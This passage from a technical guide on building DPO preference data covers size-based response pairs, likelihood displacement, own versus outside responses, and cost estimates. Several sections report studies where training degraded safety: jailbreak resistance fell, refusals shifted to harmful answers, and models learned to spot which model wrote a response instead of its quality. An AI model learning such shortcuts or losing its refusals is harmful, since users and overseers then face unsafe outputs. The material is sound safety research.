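Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. The trained model's performance rose with the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data followed the same pattern.

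The quality of the chosen responses mattered when it was low, since those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the trained model, helped less than the size of the difference between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the model that wrote them was about as good as the trained model, using a better one added little. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model better than the trained one, and it kept improving as that model got better. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model gained more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. The starting model had already been through SFT on strong responses, which may have left less for more SFT to add.

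Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion-parameter model. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable, which the DPO loss allows as long as the rejected ones fall further. Geng and colleagues suspect this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because the model learns to avoid good behaviour. A small quality difference alone would explain a lack of improvement more easily than a decline. A developer using strong responses on both sides therefore has reason to check whether the chosen ones are becoming less probable.

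### What the theorem explains

Geng and colleagues also prove, in the much simpler setting of logistic regression, that a student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is. Each model sorts points into two classes. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher's labels and away from the other's.

Each model corresponds to a direction in space, and it is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. With suitable training settings and enough dimensions, the student improves if

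$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \text{noise}$$

Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The useful signal, on the left side, is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the noise must be below 0.072. A better student gets less signal from the same teachers, about 0.02 if its cosine is 0.95.

The noise term measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. Mistakes that both teachers make tend to cancel out. Mistakes that the student and the better teacher make but the worse teacher doesn't do harm, because training rewards them. In a space with many dimensions, the errors of randomly chosen teachers will rarely line up with the student's. By the paper's formula, about 3,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of random teacher pairs to satisfy the condition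 in this example. But language models aren't random in this sense, because they learn from much of the same text and may well make the same mistakes.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a large improvement. If all three models' errors are unrelated, the student in the example can improve only from 79.5% to 79.6%. Training for too long would eventually reduce its accuracy to about 55%, similar to the overshooting with bold headings. If the two teachers share the same kinds of mistakes but the student makes different ones, more of the errors cancel and the student could reach about 88%. This may be one reason to pair two models of different sizes from the same family.

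### How weak the weak model was

The "weak" 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on average than the trained model and beat it on seven of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used. On MATH, it scored 63.1 and the trained model scored 31.2. The trained model gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks and 2.6 on the other four. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning from a model that was better at the task.

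This can't explain all of the improvement. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the trained model rose from 71.3 to 78.6, although the Qwen model scored only 64.0. On AlpacaEval, the trained model scored 36.1 and the Qwen model scored 17.8.

The pair of 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter models provides a stricter test because the larger of the two beat the trained model only on MATH. Training raised the MATH score by 8.7 points, but the average gain on the other ten benchmarks was just over one point. These results are evidence that a model can learn from weaker responses, but the effect is smaller than the headline result suggests.

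The recipe removes strong models only from the preference stage. Small models may still get some of their ability from larger ones, since developers often train them on text that larger models wrote. The Tülu starting model, for example, was trained on GPT-4o's responses during SFT.

### Tests on reasoning and search

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on pairs of responses written only by models that performed worse overall than it did. The pairs came from 7,473 school maths problems. Qwen3 8B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3 when Llama 3.2 3B's responses were preferred over the 1B version's, to 74.7 with Qwen3 4B over 1.7B, and to 77.2 with DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B. DeepSeek created the last two models by training small models on the outputs of its much larger R1, so the most useful pair again derived from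 a strong model.

Sun and colleagues also checked the labels against correct answers. Exact matching could separate the two responses in only about a fifth of pairs. In most of the others, both were wrong. Among the pairs that exact matching could separate, the size rule picked the right response 66–67% of the time on reasoning tasks and 85–89% on search tasks. This result is less favourable than the 80.5% agreement with GPT-4o, although exact matching ignores differences in reasoning between two wrong answers.

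Some pairs failed even though the models belonged to the same family. ZeroSearch uses a simulated search engine to train models to search. Qwen3 8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, fell by 1.3 points when it was trained to prefer the 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model's responses to the 3-billion-parameter model's. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained on simulations of different difficulty and so had learned different habits. Size is a safer basis for pairing models when they have had similar training.

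Training the model on pairs from several families at once didn't help. Its reasoning average was 74.9, about the same as the mean for the three pairs used separately. Sun and colleagues raised the average to 79.3 by training a separate add-on for each pair and merging the add-ons.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the idea on Nemotron 8B, a reasoning model. They ranked solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model above those from a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking the answers. On maths, DPO on these pairs worked about as well as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, however, made Nemotron worse. Using stronger models for the chosen solutions barely changed the results on maths, the subject of the training data, but improved performance in science and coding.

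To test whether correct answers accounted for the gains, Lee and colleagues built pairs from a single 4-billion-parameter model. Ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones raised the maths score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, the best result. Reversing the ranking also brought a small improvement. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. But the gain from reversed pairs could also come from DPO training itself, and a run with randomly ordered pairs would help separate the two explanations.

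They also had a 120-billion-parameter judge score the reasoning in each solution. The 5,000 pairs with the largest score differences worked about as well as all 16,500, and the most useful measure was whether each step followed from the last. Selecting pairs this way reduces the amount of training but requires the strong judge that the method was meant to avoid.

### When the pair teaches the wrong difference

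*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* provides the main evidence against relying on two models. It compares the judged OLMo 2 preference data, which includes responses from many models, with responses to the same prompts from only two. In the first experiment, the judged data raised the average scores of all six models by 0.5 to 3.8 points, while ranking Qwen3 4B's responses above Qwen3 0.6B's changed them by between −3.0 and +1.6 points. With OLMo 2 1B, for which the judged data was designed, that data added 4.8 points, while five different pairs of models had effects between −0.9 and +0.7.

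The paper's explanation is that any habit that differs between the two writers also predicts which response is chosen. If a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones have some feature, guessing the order from that feature alone is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model opens 80% of emails with pleasantries and the smaller one 30%, a guess based only on the opening will pick the larger model's email 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models won't change this. The trained model can therefore get most pairs right by learning to write pleasantries, without writing better emails. If the pairs come from a varied pool of models, pleasantries appear more evenly in preferred and rejected emails, unless the better models also tend to use them more often.

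The data contained shortcuts like this. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. The OLMo 2 pairs differed little in length but still performed poorly, so length can't be the only cause. In one dataset, features such as bold text and the way a response marked its final answer were enough to tell the two models' responses to maths problems apart almost perfectly. The paper doesn't test what happens when those features are removed, so the evidence linking them to poor performance is indirect.

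A further test partly supports the explanation. It used responses from nine models and ranked them by the models' benchmark scores, without a judge. This gave better results than the average single pair for three of the four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain was 2.0 points, compared with 0.8 for the average single pair and 3.8 for the judged data.

These results don't directly contradict the original recipe, because none of the runs used the same pair of Qwen 2.5 models or the same Tülu starting model. Some of the models that wrote the responses, such as Qwen3 32B, were also far stronger than the models being trained, so the experiments mainly test labelling by size. Length may be another difference. In the original recipe, the *rejected* responses were longer on average (777 tokens compared with 709), possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the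 limit. A model could learn from such pairs simply to avoid repetition, which would still be useful. The newer results show that the success with Tülu doesn't carry over to every pair of models, so a developer should test a pair on a small scale first.

### Use in Olmo 3 and side effects

The chosen responses in *Olmo 3*'s size-based pairs came from a strong model, Qwen3 32B. More SFT on these responses made the model being trained worse, but they became useful again when paired with much worse responses. This fits the idea that a model can learn from a comparison when it no longer benefits from imitation, but it isn't evidence that weak chosen responses are enough. The best number of pairs also varied by task, so a developer who stops training when one score peaks may lose performance on another.

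Pairs based on size can also pass on unwanted differences. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, the Tülu model trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's still refused openly harmful requests. But its average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so the preferred responses came from the less resistant model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell, to 82.0, with a Llama pair in which the larger model was more resistant.

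Such effects are hard to spot by reading the data. Ai2, which develops Olmo, quotes a warning from researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, that a preference dataset's implied instructions "cannot be naively inspected, understood, and debugged". A developer can learn more by testing both models for unwanted behaviour before generating any pairs. If the larger model is easier to jailbreak or more likely to agree with users, the rule that prefers its responses will mark the ones showing those behaviours as better too.

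## Deciding whose responses go into the pairs

When the two responses in a pair come from different writers, a model can learn what distinguishes the writers instead of what makes one response better. A developer can avoid this by taking both responses from the model being trained. Training then also targets the mistakes that model actually makes. But if the researcher's model never opens an email with the request, none of the pairs will include an example of an email that does.

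A stronger model can supply that draft, and a pool of models can supply many different ones. But their responses may be far from anything the trained model would write. For example, a model that already spells correctly learns nothing from a rejected email full of another model's spelling mistakes.

### What DPO does with an improbable response

Each DPO update moves the model in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

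The first gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and the second lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight. That weight depends on the margin, which measures change since the reference model, so at the start of training it is the same whether the chosen response is likely or extremely unlikely.

The loss can therefore approach zero while the model remains very unlikely to write the chosen response. Suppose both responses are 300 tokens long and $\beta = 0.1$. If each token of the chosen response becomes about 9% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 8% less, the margin is 5 and the loss is only 0.007. If the chosen response started with a log-probability of −400, it is now at −375, and the model will still almost never write it.

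When training makes a rejected response less likely, what the model writes instead depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.1%, the rejected one has 60%, and all others together have 39.9%. If training could adjust each response's score separately, raising the chosen response's score by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 would change the probabilities to 0.4% for the chosen response, 35% for the rejected one and 64% for the others. Nearly all the probability that the rejected response loses goes to responses that nobody ranked.

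### Why both probabilities can fall

In that simplified case, the chosen response always gains a little probability. In a real model, responses share parameters, so the chosen one can lose probability too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

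A small example shows how this can happen. A model scores each word by how well the word's vector matches the model's internal state, and training moves that state towards the chosen word's vector minus the rejected one's. Let the chosen word "No" be $(1, 1)$, the rejected word "Never" be $(2, 0)$, and "Yes" be $(-1, 1)$. "No" minus "Never" is $(-1, 1)$, which cancels much of the negative meaning they share. One step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 85%, 5% and 10%, they would become about 53%, 0.4% and 46%.

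For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measured similarity with a score based on the model's internal states as it processes each response. The most similar pairs contributed most to the fall. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Two samples from one model often resemble each other, so taking both responses from the trained model doesn't remove this risk.

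Very improbable rejected responses cause a different problem, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the "squeezing effect". Pushing down a rejected word's probability raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability. Suppose the rejected word has a probability of 1%, the most likely word 70% and another good word 5%. A large push can, on its own, raise the most likely word to 83% and cut the other good word to 3%. The effect grows during training as rejected responses become less probable, and those written by another model are often improbable from the start.

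A fall in the chosen response's probability does no harm if equally good responses become more likely instead. It is also too common to count as an error in itself. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell sharply, even on test pairs the model had not trained on. A developer has to read new samples from the model to see which responses became more likely.

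### A safety test of seven data sources

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of the pairs affects safety. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with SFT on a mix of general and safety examples, then trained copies of it with DPO. The DPO datasets all used the same 10,000 prompts but differed in where the responses came from and how they were ranked.

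The tests of general ability used UltraFeedback prompts and five benchmarks. No model's average varied by more than two points between sources, but some individual scores varied more. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, compared with 39% and 43% when both responses in each pair were its own. The benchmarks don't measure how well a model writes, so they can't show that the sources are equally good for chat.

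To test safety, Wang and colleagues trained other copies of the models on prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and gave them 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a request counted as successful if the response scored 5. The table averages the results over the six models. Its last column is based on a cruder test that checks for standard refusal phrases.

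| Chosen and rejected responses | Harmful requests that succeeded | Range across models | Keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% | 54% |
| Pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% | 36% |
| Original dataset, ranked by people | 26% | 4–41% | 74% |
| Pool of six similar-sized models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% | 77% |
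| A larger open model's over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% | 85% |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset, over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% | 86% |

The three worst sources all labeled outside responses as preferred over the model's own without using a judge. This held for all six models, and a second set of harmful prompts gave similar results. The strength of the outside writer can't be the cause, since GPT-4o's responses did about as badly as the human-preferred ones in the dataset.

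The evidence against mixing sources is weaker when a reward model ranks the responses. The pool of 11 models scored only eight points below the model's own responses in GPT-4o's ratings, and the pool did as well or better on the keyword test for every model.

### Evidence for a shortcut

Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise which model wrote a response. The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but fell slowly when the model being trained wrote both responses. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap. Training on pairs that were moderately easy to separate produced the safest models. Pairs of nearly indistinguishable responses probably contained little information about safety.

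A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain why such a shortcut is so attractive. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

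Suppose GPT-4o opens 40% of its responses with a phrase that the trained model uses in 2%. The ratio is 20, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the formula multiplies the weight of that opening by $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion. Real training increases the weight far less, but it does so whether or not the phrase has anything to do with safety.

Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the shortcut. They matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, removed formatting debris, and kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The success rate of harmful requests was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively. With 100 requests, each figure is uncertain by about ten points, so none of the changes clearly affected the rate.

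Another explanation is that labelling responses by which model wrote them marks some good refusals as bad. When GPT-4o and the trained model both refuse a request, the pair ranks one refusal above the other. Such pairs resemble the pairs of similar responses that made Llama 3 less safe in Razin and colleagues' work. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but a developer could by removing pairs in which both responses refuse.

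The results also don't include the models before DPO, so they don't show whether the worst pairs damaged safety or just failed to improve it. A single model judged harm, and nobody checked whether the safest models had started refusing harmless requests. The gap between 14% and 54% is too large and consistent to dismiss, but tests on larger models and disguised requests could give a different ranking.

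### Whether SPIN and DITTO share the fault

SPIN and DITTO also rank outside responses above the model's own, so they could teach the same shortcut. *More is Less* tests neither method. Its closest match is the human-preferred source, which did worst, but in that test the rejected responses were sampled only once, before three passes of training, while SPIN and DITTO keep sampling new ones.

Pan and colleagues show why this might matter. When a response comes from the current model, the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is zero, because probabilities sum to 1. Early in training, when all pairs have nearly the same weight, the gradient terms that lower the probability of rejected samples therefore cancel out on average. With small $\beta$, the remaining update is close to SFT on the chosen responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference model.

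Their experiment is consistent with this. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses had a length-corrected win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the chosen responses. On Open Assistant data, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. These small differences also fit the results in which SPIN and SFT were practically tied.

The approximation fails once the margins grow. SPIN samples only once per round, and Li and colleagues saw its gradients nearly vanish, much as the loss did in *More is Less*. DITTO has less time for this to happen because it trains for only 40 steps, but it reuses each demonstration many times. Both methods therefore plausibly share the fault, SPIN perhaps more so. Only a safety test of models trained with each method can settle the question.

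For personal style, pairs that are easy to separate aren't necessarily a problem. A classifier may identify the researcher's emails by their style, which she wants the model to learn. But it may also identify them by details unrelated to style, such as her phone number at the bottom.

### When outside responses help

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* provides the most direct evidence on timing. It reports results for models trained for two rounds with every combination of outside data and their own. The outside responses came from UltraFeedback, and the preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

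| Data in each round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 had already been trained extensively and did best with its own responses throughout. Zephyr needed outside responses first, then its own. Phi-2 barely improved with either, but outside responses were consistently better. The paper argues that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and then good examples close to its own writing.

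A further test on Zephyr supports this. Llama 3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, they added 5.4 points, while UltraFeedback's added 12.7. In a second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points, more UltraFeedback data added 3.0, and Zephyr's own responses added 12.5.

The paper also offers a way to choose the source before training. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's responses with two outside ones, which gives four comparisons. If the model's own responses win more than half of all comparisons, the developer uses them. Otherwise, the developer uses the outside ones. In the DPO experiments, which also covered two other models, this rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another training method, when it selected Llama 3's own responses for the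 second round and the win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *InCo-DPO*. A lightly trained Mistral 7B did better with pairs written by Qwen2.5 72B than with its own. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both already trained to follow instructions, did slightly better on AlpacaEval with their own responses. Llama scored 48.1% with its own and 46.9% with Qwen's, while Gemma scored 68.4% and 65.8%. The choice of outside model mattered more, as Gemma scored only 57.2% with pairs written by Athene 70B.

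They then combined the sources within a single response. The strong model writes the first two to eight tokens and the trained model writes the rest. For an email, the strong model might write "Could you look at", so the trained model has to continue with a request. This raised Llama 3 to 50.6% and Gemma to 71.9%. For Gemma, the reward model's scores rose almost to the level of the strong model's full responses, while the text stayed nearly as probable as Gemma's own. For Llama 3, the scores rose only a small part of the way to that level. The evaluation covered chat quality but not safety.

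Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, argue more strongly for using a model's own responses. They drew 64 responses per prompt from EuroLLM 9B, had a reward model score them, and trained on the resulting pairs in seven languages. When they repeated this with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, which they attributed to the responses' origin rather than their quality. But the outside model was also weaker, so the experiment doesn't separate origin from quality. The difference was also small. In joint training on all seven languages, the average gain was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 with the smaller model's.

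### Where the results conflict

These studies differ in whether a response's origin reveals its label.

| Study | Where outside responses appear | What decides the order | What the tests measure | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More is Less*, direct pairs | Chosen side only | Origin | Safety | Own |
| *More is Less*, pools | Either side | Reward model | Safety | Own by GPT-4o's ratings, the 11-model pool by keywords |
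| *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* | Both sides | Preference model | Chat | Outside for weaker models, own for Llama 3 |
| *InCo-DPO* | Both sides | Reward model | Chat | Outside for Mistral, own for Llama 3 and Gemma |
| *CROCO* | Both sides | Reward model | General benchmarks | Own, by a small margin |

When both responses in a pair come from outside, recognising the writer doesn't help the model tell which one is preferred. This may be why outside data looks harmless or useful in the chat studies and dangerous in *More is Less*. But the studies also use different tests, and a model can get better at chat while becoming less safe. Measuring both chat quality and safety on the same models would separate these explanations.

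Studies also disagree about how good the chosen response needs to be. Pan and colleagues find that the quality of the chosen response matters most. When they always rejected the worst available response, improving the chosen one raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response, changing the rejected one only moved the score between 33.6% and 36.5%. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from mediocre chosen responses by pairing them with worse ones.

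The two findings are more compatible than they seem. Geng and colleagues saw the benefit of a larger quality difference level off, and the pairs in the newer study may have been past that point. Geng and colleagues' benchmarks also included more maths and reasoning, whereas AlpacaEval rewards well-written answers, which a model can imitate directly. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, GSM8K scores stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% whichever responses they used.

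A developer can combine the two sources. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10% of the model's own responses into good outside data, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor outside data, the same change added only about two points.

### Own responses with a strong model's scores

Another compromise is to let the trained model write every response and have a strong model score them. The scores can rank whole responses, which gives ordinary preference pairs where the preferred response can't be identified by which model wrote it. In on-policy distillation, the strong model scores each token instead. Either way, the strong model can only score what the trained model writes.

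*ErrOPD* (2026) calculates the size of this effect. In standard on-policy distillation, the push towards a word is proportional to the probability that the student model already gives it. If the teacher opens 20% of emails with the request and the student does so once in about 1,400, the first push is about 0.008. Weighting words by the teacher's probabilities instead (*forward KL*) gives a push of 0.4, or 50 times as much. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations, where the probabilities of words that only the teacher favours barely change when the two models overlap little.

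Results on real tasks show a similar limit. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation raised every small model's accuracy on a single attempt. But in all 27 combinations of setup, size and benchmark, that accuracy stayed below the share of problems the model had solved at least once in many attempts before training. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems the model had never solved before. Distillation therefore mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

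Facts are particularly hard to teach a model by training it on its own outputs. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), Qwen3 4B learned to follow a teacher's step-by-step procedure perfectly but kept looking up the wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. Training with forward KL taught it the correct numbers.

A stronger teacher isn't always better. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher was the least effective at training the student. Teachers tended to succeed when their scores distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. In a theoretical example from *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a student answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time and its teacher 0.2%, but the teacher gives one wrong answer 99.7% of the time. Training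 moves the student towards that wrong answer so strongly that its accuracy falls.

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses the strong model to correct the student's own failed solutions. It keeps the corrections whose first steps the student could most easily have produced. This gave the best average accuracy of the methods compared on two models. The method has to drop any problem the strong model can't solve.

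### A small trial

A developer can compare sources on the real task before building a full dataset:

1. Take 100 prompts and collect two responses from the trained model and two from the outside source for each. Have the expert, or a judge tested against her, make the four comparisons without knowing who wrote what.
2. Build three sets of about 1,000 pairs from one larger group of prompts, using own responses, outside responses and a mixture. Use the same judge for all three. If labelling by origin is an option, add it as a fourth set.
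3. Before training, fit a simple classifier to part of each set and test whether it can tell chosen from rejected responses in the rest.
4. Train a copy of the model on each set with the same settings, and another with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Record the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, on pairs kept out of training.
5. Have the expert compare the results blind on new prompts. Test every copy, and the starting model, on harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound risky, and on a few unrelated tasks.

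The first step suggests which source will work better, and the other steps test that prediction. The safety test needs more than 100 requests if small differences matter, because at that size, when about half the requests succeed, two models have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points before the gap is clearly more than chance.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss near zero within the first few dozen steps | The model recognises the writer | Put both sources on both sides of the pairs |
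| Classifier almost always right | Length, format or a stock phrase gives away the label | Read the features it relies on, and remove any that the expert doesn't want |
| Chosen responses become less probable and new samples get worse | Pairs too similar, or rejected responses too improbable | Remove the most extreme pairs of each kind |
| Loss hardly moves | Responses too alike, or labels close to random | Recheck the judge and draw more varied responses |
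| Better style but more harmful answers | Refusals on the rejected side, or an unsafe outside writer | Check the pairs with refusals and test the outside model |
| SFT does as well as DPO | The model learns mainly from the chosen responses | Improve those first, or use SFT |

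## What each method costs

Preference data requires expert hours, judging fees, and computing time for generating responses and training. Nearly every method also needs people to check the results, and commercial models come with limits on how developers may use their outputs. The price of one dataset can be misleading because only some of this work carries over to the next model or task.

### What a developer pays for again

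| Cost | Another round with the same model | A new trained model | A new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | Reuse | Reuse | Write new ones |
| A strong model's responses | Reuse | Reuse until the trained model catches up | Generate again |
| The trained model's responses | Sample again | Sample again | Sample again |
| Labels on the trained model's responses | Label again | Label again | Label again |
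| Judging instruction or rubric | Reuse | Reuse | Rewrite |
| Test of the judge | Spot check | Retest on the new model's responses | Full test |
| Training run | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Final evaluation | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

Preference pairs written entirely by other models stay useful longest. For example, developers have trained many different models on UltraFeedback, but only its creators paid for the GPT-4 scores.

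### Fees for a strong model

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens and wants two 500-token responses to each. Writing the responses takes 4 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. To judge a pair, a model reads a 300-token instruction, the prompt and both responses, then writes a reason and verdict totaling 100 tokens. Judging every pair in both orders takes 30 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

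On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 on 27 September, before it released GPT-6.2. Both companies charge half price for batch jobs, which suit this work because it doesn't need immediate answers.

| Model | Batch price per million tokens, input / output | Judging | Writing | Both |
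|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $200 | $270 | $470 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $160 | $216 | $376 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $80 | $108 | $188 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $1 / $5 | $40 | $54 | $94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 / $0.25 | $2 | $2.70 | $4.70 |

The most expensive model costs 100 times as much as the cheapest, so it's worth testing whether a cheap one agrees with the expert well enough. Reasoning can also raise the cost of judging, from $80 to $280 if Opus 5.5 reasons for 1,000 tokens before each verdict and the provider charges for those tokens as output.

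Showing the judge examples of an expert's work adds much less. Seven emails totalling 2,000 tokens would add $80 to the Opus 5.5 bill at the normal batch rate. Anthropic charges 5% of this model's input price for recently cached text, so the extra cost could fall to about $4 if the emails were read from the cache on every call.

### Computing time

Generating a token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, one multiplication and one addition. For 10 million tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs

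$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 = 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, and a 3-billion-parameter model needs $6 \times 10^{16}$. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes the rejected half, the total falls to $4.5 \times 10^{16}$. An 8-billion-parameter model sampling its own responses needs $1.6 \times 10^{17}$.

If a processor sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second, the 70-billion-parameter model takes just under four hours and the 3-billion-parameter one takes ten minutes. Real jobs can be much slower, because a model generates one token at a time and small batches leave most of the processor idle. The estimate also leaves out the time spent reading the prompts.

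Training can easily take more compute than generation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and DPO needs two more for the reference model. One pass over these responses with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $6.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, 14 times as many as the two small models used to write them. Using an even smaller model in place of a 3-billion-parameter one to write the responses would save almost no compute overall.

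The developer also needs a model she can train. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so anyone starting now has to use another provider or a model with downloadable weights.

### The full budget

People's time is harder to price. Two 500-token responses come to about 750 words, so reading and comparing them might take four minutes. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take 667 hours. The DITTO study paid its participants $30 an hour in 2024, which would bring the total to about $20,000, or $2 per comparison. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more, so 10,000 would cost at least $10,000 and possibly over $100,000. A lawyer's or doctor's time would cost far more than $30 an hour.

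The table assumes that an expert also audits 400 pairs wherever a model or a rule supplied the labels. It also assumes that the strong model is Opus 5.5 and that the model being trained has 8 billion parameters.

| Method | People's time | Model fees | Operations to generate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on the model's own responses | 667 hours, $20,000 | – | $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ |
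| Strong writer and judge | 27 hours, $800 | $188 | Included in the fees |
| Strong judge, model's own responses | 27 hours, $800 | $80 | $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Two small models, ranked by size | 27 hours, $800 | – | $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Seven demonstrations, with DITTO | 2 hours, $50 | – | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |

The audit is the largest item in the budget and costs far more than the model fees, but it is the only item that shows whether the labels are right. Using two small models instead of a strong writer and judge saves less than $200 at this scale. That saving grows with the number of prompts, while the audit stays about the same size.

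The row for demonstrations assumes 280 sampled responses and 15 minutes of writing per demonstration. This method produces a model for one person's style on a narrow range of tasks, while the other methods cover 10,000 different prompts.

Every method also needs a final evaluation after each training run. Comparing 200 new responses with the old model's would take about 13 hours and cost $400. With four rounds of training on the model's own responses, the evaluations would cost $1,600 and the judging fees $320.

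### How the budget compares with published costs

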